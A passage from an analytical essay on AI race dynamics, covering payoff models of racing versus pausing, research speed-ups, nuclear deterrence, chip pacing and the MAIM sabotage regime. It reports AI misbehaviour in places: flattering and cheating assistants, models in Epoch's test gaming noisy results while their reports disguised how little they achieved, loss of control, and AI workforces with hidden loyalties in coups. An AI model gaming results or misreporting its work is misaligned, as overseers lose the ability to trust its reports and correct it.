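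Companies' greater experience with testing could explain some of this change. But Brundage argues that, in that case, they would have fixed more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding assistants reportedly cheated on the problems they were given. This evidence is only suggestive, because he did not compare companies facing different amounts of competition.

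These failures were minor compared with what Brundage fears as armed forces adopt AI. The dangers include a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening, a biological attack planned with AI's help, and a loss of control. A race could cause any of these without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so it could be self-defeating even if Katzke and Futerman's starting assumption is wrong.

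Brundage thinks the immediate incentives favour cutting corners, but that countries have a "higher-level incentive", which they do not yet see clearly, to escape the race. He wants them to agree on standards for safety and security, check that everyone follows them, and reward those who take part. He says the cost would be trivial compared with what developers are spending to make AI more capable.

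Rendall and colleagues describe three ways a race could go badly for the United States: China might win, the competition might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI. They add that if the United States discovered how to align a superintelligence, it would have a reason to share the method even without trusting China, because no state wants its rival to lose control of one. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

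Sharing the method would reduce what Tan calls the saviour premium, because neither side could so easily justify an early launch by claiming that its rival was careless. It would also signal that the country sharing it did not want to race. But a rival would still need time to apply the method, and might not take that time if it expected to lose.

### When fear of catastrophe outweighs fear of defeat

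All these arguments depend on how leaders compare losing control of the AI with losing the race. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than total defeat, which Armstrong and colleagues do not, and calculate how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause.

In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. If control is lost, both get −*C*. Four variables describe the contest:

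- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is the difference between winning and losing safely. It ranges from 0 to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations, a higher value gives luck a larger role in deciding who wins.
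- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how far a catastrophe falls below zero. It can be greater than 1, the value of a safe win.

The safety level, *s*, is the probability that the winner keeps control of its superintelligence. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing in this model means taking every precaution, and one of the states still eventually builds a superintelligence.

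If both states choose the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that races while the other pauses gains speed, which Roussel and colleagues measure as *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. When *σ* is 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and if the two states are level, the one that races alone has an 82 per cent chance of winning.

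Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. Its best choice is to pause if *C* is at least:

- *WL*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1, when the rival pauses
- *sWL*(*e*^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1, when the rival races

For two level states, *L* is 0.5. If *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, the thresholds are:

- Rival pauses: 0.5 × 0.777/0.15 − 1 ≈ 1.6
- Rival races: 0.85 × 0.5 × 3.482/0.15 − 1 ≈ 8.9

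The thresholds are far apart because a state can do much more to prevent a catastrophe when its rival is careful. Pausing cuts the total risk from about 12 per cent to zero if the rival also pauses, but only from 15 per cent to about 12 if the rival races. If the rival races, pausing also lowers the state's own chance of winning from 50 per cent to 18.

The next table gives a state's payoffs for three values of *C*.

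| Outcome for a state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1 and a trust dilemma when *C* is 4. When *C* is 10, a state does slightly better by pausing, even if its rival races.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, since a state gains less from speed when luck matters more. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

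The results can also be expressed in terms of enmity. On the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), the gap between victory and defeat as a share of the gap between victory and catastrophe. In a level race with *σ* at 0.1, a state with enmity above about 0.39 should race regardless of what its rival does, and one with enmity below about 0.10 should pause regardless.

### Four strategic worlds

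When one state is ahead, the two have different thresholds. Roussel and colleagues identify four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- Preemption: mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
- Trust: mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- Safe Harmony: mutual pausing is the only stable outcome.
- Subversion: the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give these ranges of *C* when *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1.

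| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A small lead (a gap of 0.1) makes the laggard more tempted to race than if the two were level, which widens the Preemption range. But it also makes pausing less risky for the front-runner, and a less severe catastrophe is enough to make mutual pausing the only stable outcome.

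With a gap of 0.2, a front-runner that pauses still has a 62 per cent chance of beating a laggard that races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38, which is why it takes the risk in Subversion. The total chance of catastrophe is under 6 per cent when only the laggard races, compared with 15 if both do. This gives some support to people who want a comfortable lead, provided the leader uses it to be careful.

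### What this means for Type-2a

Two evenly matched states in an AI race could have a dominant incentive to deploy early, a conditional one, or none. When *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, which of these applies depends on *C*.

| Cost of lost control | Incentive to race | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Dominant: racing is better whatever the rival does | Type-2a |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Conditional: racing is better only if the rival is likely enough to race | Type-2a if the states can't establish enough trust |
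| Above 8.9 | Absent: pausing is better whatever the rival does | Not Type-2a |

Even if each side wants to race only when the other does, mutual fear could start an AI race that neither wanted, as it could start a war in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. But preventing such a race may take less than effective global governance. Inspections might be enough if they convinced each side that the other was pausing. If each side would prefer to race whatever the other did, the remedy would have to change the payoffs, for example through penalties or a shared prize.

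Above 8.9, a well-informed state would not launch an unverified system even to stop a rival from doing so. Someone might still launch one by mistake or for unusual motives, but the danger would no longer come from the ordinary incentives that define Type-2a.

Not all other models allow for this last possibility. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, however bad a catastrophe would be. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends another model to include cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

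### How firm the thresholds are

The 15 per cent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often about 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. An earlier survey put the combined risk of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. None of these figures measures the model's risk, which is the chance that a state loses control because it launched a superintelligence without taking every precaution.

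In the model, the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. In the next table, the risk varies but the gain in speed is fixed. The states are again level, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1.

| Risk if the winner raced | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | *C* above 38 | *C* above 171 |
| 5% | *C* above 6.8 | *C* above 32 |
| 15% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
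| 30% | *C* above 0.3 | *C* above 3.1 |

The model also assumes that pausing removes all the risk. If a winner that paused still had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the thresholds for a 15 per cent racing risk would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. Pausing is worth less if nobody knows how to use the extra time to make AI safe.

Some of the other simplifications could affect the result in either direction. In the model, the states choose only once, and the race ends when either succeeds. In reality, a state that paused could reverse its decision, and a loser might later launch its own system. Governments also answer to parties and voters, and Roussel and colleagues note that a four-year presidential term may reward decisions that harm a country in the long run.

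### Leaders who do not accept the argument

Whether a state races depends on how dangerous its leaders believe racing is. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 1 per cent would race against a careful rival unless the catastrophe had a *C* of more than 38. If the true risk is 15 per cent, racing is far more dangerous than that leader thinks, but the leader still has an incentive to race.

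One sceptical government can be enough to start a race. Suppose two evenly matched states both accept the 15 per cent figure, but one puts *C* at 4 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would have preferred a mutual pause, but its best reply is now to race as well. It would pause while its rival raced only if it put *C* above 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries later that year. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. The letter and declaration are evidence that people take the danger seriously, but not of how much advantage a government would give up to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has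 shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Leaders may also accept the 15 per cent risk but consider total defeat as bad as a catastrophe. In that case *W* is 1 and *C* is 0, and racing is the best choice for level states whatever the rival does. Evidence that AI is dangerous would not necessarily change these leaders' minds, because the calculation already includes the risk. A credible promise that the loser would keep its independence and share the benefits might do more, since it would reduce *W*.

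Even two governments that feared catastrophe more than defeat would need some confidence in each other before they paused. In the level race with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same.

| Cost of lost control | Chance of the rival pausing that makes a pause worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |

Poor inspections might be good enough when *C* is 6 but not when it is 2. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which other states could observe without entering them. They also think inspectors could distinguish such a project from most civilian AI. But they acknowledge this would be harder if developers could spread the work across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

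Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Brundage, are less hopeful about traditional arms control for AI. They argue that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical and closely connected, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general but think a ban on superintelligence projects alone would avoid the problem.

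A ban of that kind would be easier to check than the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, where both states keep working and take every precaution. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, but not whether the people inside are waiting for their safety test results.

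## How decisive and lasting a first mover's lead would be

Supporters and critics of racing disagree first about how much the winner would gain, and the answer affects whether a state should race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the winner takes everything, a state evenly matched with a careful rival should race when it rates the harm from losing control below 1.6 on the model's scale. If winning brings only half that advantage, the threshold falls to about 0.3.

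Today's leads are months long, which is too short for the leader to dominate anyone. In the usual account, such a lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research.

### How months could become years

Suppose two projects are three months apart, and the leader builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival builds an equivalent system three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in thirty months at its old speed.

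After that the rival also works ten times faster, so the gap stops growing. The leader is still three months ahead on the calendar, but its technology is ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. The rival makes each new discovery only three months after the leader does. To dominate the rival, the leader would have to turn its discoveries into working weapons or other sources of power very quickly, and factories may not speed up as much as research.

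Many experts take the possibility of a tenfold speed-up seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR reviewed staffing records, employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed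 about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the material METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, so it evidently thinks those developers could copy some of its methods.

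The next table shows how far ahead a leader would be when its rival reached the point where the leader's speed-up began. The lead is measured in months of progress at the pace before the speed-up.

| Lead on the calendar | Research 1.4 times faster | Research twice as fast | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.2 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 months | 8.4 | 12 | 60 |
| 9 months | 12.6 | 18 | 90 |

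At METR's central estimate, a three-month lead grows to six months, which is useful but far shorter than the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner cites. The table's figures also apply only if the rival gets no speed-up of its own in the meantime. If the rival's researchers already use AI, the leader gains less.

Some forecasters expect the acceleration to grow soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. They had not expected this much acceleration so early, and now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, the group member who expected such a system soonest had given it a 50%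 chance of arriving before 2029.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found much weaker results when it asked AI systems to do a whole research project by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test of two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to invent a training method as good as a recently published one by human researchers that neither model had seen.

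Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their results look better, and their reports disguised how little they had achieved. Newer models that had probably read the original paper during training did better but still failed to match its result, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

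Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The results are also compatible with METR's. An AI that halves the time a research project takes doubles its speed, even if people still have all the ideas. To make the project ten times faster, AI must cut the time by 90 per cent, which means also doing most of the work that Sol and Fable 5 did badly. Anthropic's own figures illustrate the difference. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

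AI is already lengthening leads somewhat. A tenfold speed-up would require automating much more of the work, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Why nuclear weapons limit a lead

The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a country years ahead of its rivals might be unable to dominate those with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities. With nuclear weapons, even the losing side can destroy cities. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority hasn't stopped it from developing more.

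Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the country with the AI lead would need a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026).

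Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker would have to find all of them at once in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, because a single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Radar hardly works in seawater, so navies mostly rely on listening, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

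Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99 per cent increases that to 90 per cent, but the enemy still runs a one-in-ten risk of losing several of its own cities. A method that found either every submarine or none would have better odds of destroying all ten, but the enemy couldn't test it on the real target.

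Mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, so it could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search or bomb. But crews can move their launchers at night, hide them in tunnels or under netting, and surround them with decoys. In a crisis, the defender could also disable the attacker's satellites. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI.

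Missile defence has the opposite problem, because the defender has to stop every incoming missile. Decoys cost less than the missiles that intercept them, and some new weapons can change course unpredictably in flight. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs across the border. He also mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

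Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on the networks that control nuclear weapons may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. It might delay the response long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining launchers and submarines. But rehearsing the attack could start a nuclear war. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders or communications. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could launch a retaliatory strike.

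Even with nuclear deterrence, an AI leader could gain serious first-mover advantages, though they would fall well short of world domination. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed. Fearon accepts that the first user of AI-enabled weapons might seize disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. If China gained the lead, it might be able to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

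The countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy describes a contest between how fast AI progresses and how fast threatened states can adapt their forces. A state that needs two years to redesign its forces could be in danger if its rival makes thirty months of AI progress in three months. It might also miss the danger, because outsiders can't easily see that a rival has become better at analysing intelligence. But the attacker also needs time to build the new sensors and missiles, train people to use them and persuade its leaders to trust them.

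### Could a superintelligence find a way round deterrence?

Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic objection, suggesting that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The gorillas could list every danger they knew and still not think of guns. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

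Fearon anticipates this reply. He says that if we assume a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it. Racing to build one would also make little sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He therefore looks for things that no intelligence could do. For instance, if a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the result beforehand.

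The coin toss shows that some limits apply however intelligent the attacker is. The arguments about submarines are weaker in this respect, since they concern detection methods that people already understand, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent entirely new ones. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main worry.

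A country's leaders would still have to decide whether to trust what the AI told them. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to fire hundreds of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test. If the country had skipped verification to win the race, its leaders would have even less reason to trust the claim, because the system might have goals of its own.

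Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a lead of a year or two would be enough to dominate a nuclear power, but it can't rule out that a superintelligence could someday do so. It also does little to reduce the worry about losing control of an AI, since one that had escaped its operators might have no cities for anyone to threaten.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. One measure of its length is the gap between the best models that companies sell and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In cybersecurity, that gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

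Estimates of American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones are similar or slightly longer. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on copying.

All these figures may understate the lead that matters most in a race, because they mainly cover models that outsiders can use. A developer can use a stronger model in its own research before releasing it.

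A rival that is behind can still be formidable. In a controlled test, Epoch found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Followers also benefit from the leader's work. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), steal a model, or hire people who know how its developers made it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore divide Chinese capabilities into those that China could produce alone and those that depend on the United States. They think the important question is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down.

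In a hypothetical example, China is six months behind the United States, and both countries make twelve months of progress a year. If the United States then halves its pace, the part of China's progress that depends on American work also slows by half.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the United States | China's new pace per year | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months of progress | 1 year |
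| Half | 9 months of progress | 2 years |
| All | 6 months of progress | Never |

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to defend an American slowdown. If American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal. The half-and-half case is probably too pessimistic about the later stages, because copying becomes less useful as the follower approaches the leader.

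Copying makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve. If a rival could steal a new system within weeks, the developer would have almost no time to exploit it, however fast its research had become. A company that expected this would gain less by launching early and more by improving its security first.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that Americans worry too much about their lead of a few months. Parrack assumes that slower development would be safer and asks whether it would endanger national security. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, perhaps by limiting the computing power that companies devote to it, while continuing to put AI to use.

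Parrack thinks the real American advantage is computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much as China. Wang estimates roughly seven times as much, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once and more copies of the AI systems that help with research. Research speed rises less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times faster if their models are equally good. On these figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed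 with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security or paying customers.

Computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would let the United States field several AI defenders for every AI attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

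Pacing would not necessarily cause much delay either. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A company that moved more steadily might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also have time to protect its models from spies, who could otherwise suddenly erase the American lead.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of one Chinese laboratory would have slightly less than four such Chinese laboratories combined. The United States as a whole would still be far ahead, but its companies would be duplicating each other's work.

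Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was holding back. They already leak heavily. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia alone. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Goujon and Reynolds think Washington could enforce its controls strictly or bargain them away, but consider a middle path more likely.

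An advantage in chips can also fade faster than Parrack's "multiyear lead" might suggest. Epoch finds that the computing power the world adds each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 60 per cent of all AI computing power is less than a year old. If China gained unrestricted access to the best chips, the chips America already had would matter less and less.

The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. To avoid this, American officials would have to know how capable both sides' systems were. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If officials misjudged them and China were first to build a system that made research ten times faster, a 1.9-fold American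 advantage from chips would not make up the difference.

Parrack's case is therefore strongest for a moderate slowdown, with tight controls on chips and a reserve of computing power that American companies could switch back to research. If the case is right, the United States has little reason to deploy unverified AI to save a few months. China could draw a different conclusion from the same numbers, because a country with far fewer chips may see an early breakthrough as its only chance.

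### What a company could win

A company's usual reward for leading is commercial success, which falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage but can still be a reason to launch early. A better model also attracts investors and talented staff, and may help the company build the next one sooner.

To gain a decisive advantage over its own government, a company would have to conceal what its system could do, act before officials understood it, or have allies inside the government. The government normally has far more power. It controls the army and the police, and it can cut off electricity to a data centre or arrest the people who run it.

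Fearon cites research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how this might happen through "AI-enabled coups", in which the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officials build a workforce of AI systems that is loyal only to them. These systems might come to control robots and drones, and their true loyalties could be hard to detect. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that secrecy would be possible, because even its invited inspectors could not publish most of their best evidence. However, a government could demand more than METR could.

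Nuclear deterrence would give little protection against such a coup, because a government can't credibly threaten to bomb its own cities. In this respect, a decisive advantage at home may be easier to gain than one over a foreign nuclear power. But the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios rather than real cases. A government that saw the danger could also take over the project first, which would transfer the company's lead to the state.

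### Why belief is enough

Governments act on the lead they think AI could give, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI. A leader who expects a rival to escape nuclear deterrence has a reason to race, or to sabotage the rival, even if the submarines that deter the rival would all stay hidden. For this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani urge governments not to describe AI as a wonder weapon.

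Roussel and colleagues' model shows how much harm the mistake could do. Suppose two evenly matched states assign losing control a penalty of 1, which puts catastrophe as far below total defeat as victory is above it, and nuclear weapons limit the winner to half the advantage it would have if it took everything. If both states know about this limit, each prefers to pause as long as the other does, and mutual pausing is worth 0.75 to each.

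If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, each will race whatever the other does. Their true payoff falls to about 0.49, and they accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a prize half as large as they think. One government with this mistaken belief would be enough to draw both into the race, as would one that underrates the danger.

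## Whether the race gives rivals a reason to attack first

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage can attack the rival's AI project instead of hurrying its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this expectation alone is enough to create an incentive to attack.

### Attacking and deploying early

The fear that a rival will win the race can tempt a country to attack first as well as to deploy AI early. A country too far behind to win can't deploy early, but it can still attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which might prefer war if it could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal its models.

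An early deployment endangers everyone by accident if the system escapes control, while an attack deliberately harms one country and endangers others if it grows into a nuclear war. The attacker also has to act sooner, because it aims to stop the rival before the rival's system is ready.

The leader and its rival can make each other's fears worse. A leader that expects an attack has a reason to finish its AI quickly, even if that means skipping tests. Its rival may notice the hurry and decide it must attack sooner. Skipping tests also gives the rival a second reason to attack, because an AI launched without them could harm the rival's own people.

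States that feared a rival's rise have started preventive wars before, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger because the United States and China could already go to war over it.

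### The rival AI deployment problem

Suppose a government has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears what the rival would do with it. The rival AI deployment problem is the question of how to respond. There are three broad options:

- Acquiescence: the government lets the rival go ahead.
- Agreement before deployment: the two sides settle when the rival may deploy its system and what it may use the system for.
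- Coercion: the government threatens to delay or stop the project, through sanctions, covert operations or military force.

Great powers seldom accept such a loss of position, but some have. Britain let the United States overtake it in the twentieth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its own nuclear monopoly. Accepting the loss avoids a war but leaves the rival free to deploy an unverified system.

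An agreement could forbid deployment until the developer had shown that its system was aligned. Both sides might accept that rule, since neither wants a system that nobody controls. They would find it harder to agree on how the owner could use an aligned system, and harder still to make sure the owner kept to those limits. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it.

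A state can coerce a rival without reaching an agreement with it, but coercion may only delay the rival. American and Israeli sabotage set back Iran's nuclear programme in the late 2000s without ending it. After each failed attempt, the attacker is also tempted to try something more violent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of coercion could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

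1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first mainly by spying on them.
2. When a project looks like a bid for dominance, or seems likely to escape control, other states threaten to disrupt it.
3. If the project continues, they begin with limited, covert sabotage and move gradually towards open attacks, so that the developer has several chances to back down.
4. Since every state expects this response, none makes the bid.

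Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They consider it the most likely route to a decisive lead and one plausible route to a loss of control.

The conditions for MAIM are demanding. States must be able to see what their rivals are doing, share some idea of what would provoke an attack, and make believable threats. Their own projects must also stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI facilities in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They want governments to discuss red lines (the actions that would trigger sabotage) and eventually to let inspectors into each other's data centres.

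MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Secure second-strike forces discouraged a nuclear attack because the victim could still retaliate, whereas under MAIM states threaten sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They say that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make this less chaotic.

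### Red lines that are hard to see

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research is automated gradually. David Abecassis makes this objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development. A developer could hand slightly more of its research to AI each month without ever giving rivals a clear reason to act. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun.

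Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A foreign government has to judge the model's capabilities from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress is harder to observe than MAIM's designers admit.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist.

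Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague and still work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. But vagueness is more dangerous when one side may not know that it is close to provoking a response. Destroying a power grid is plainly hostile, whereas a company that automates its research may think it is doing ordinary business.

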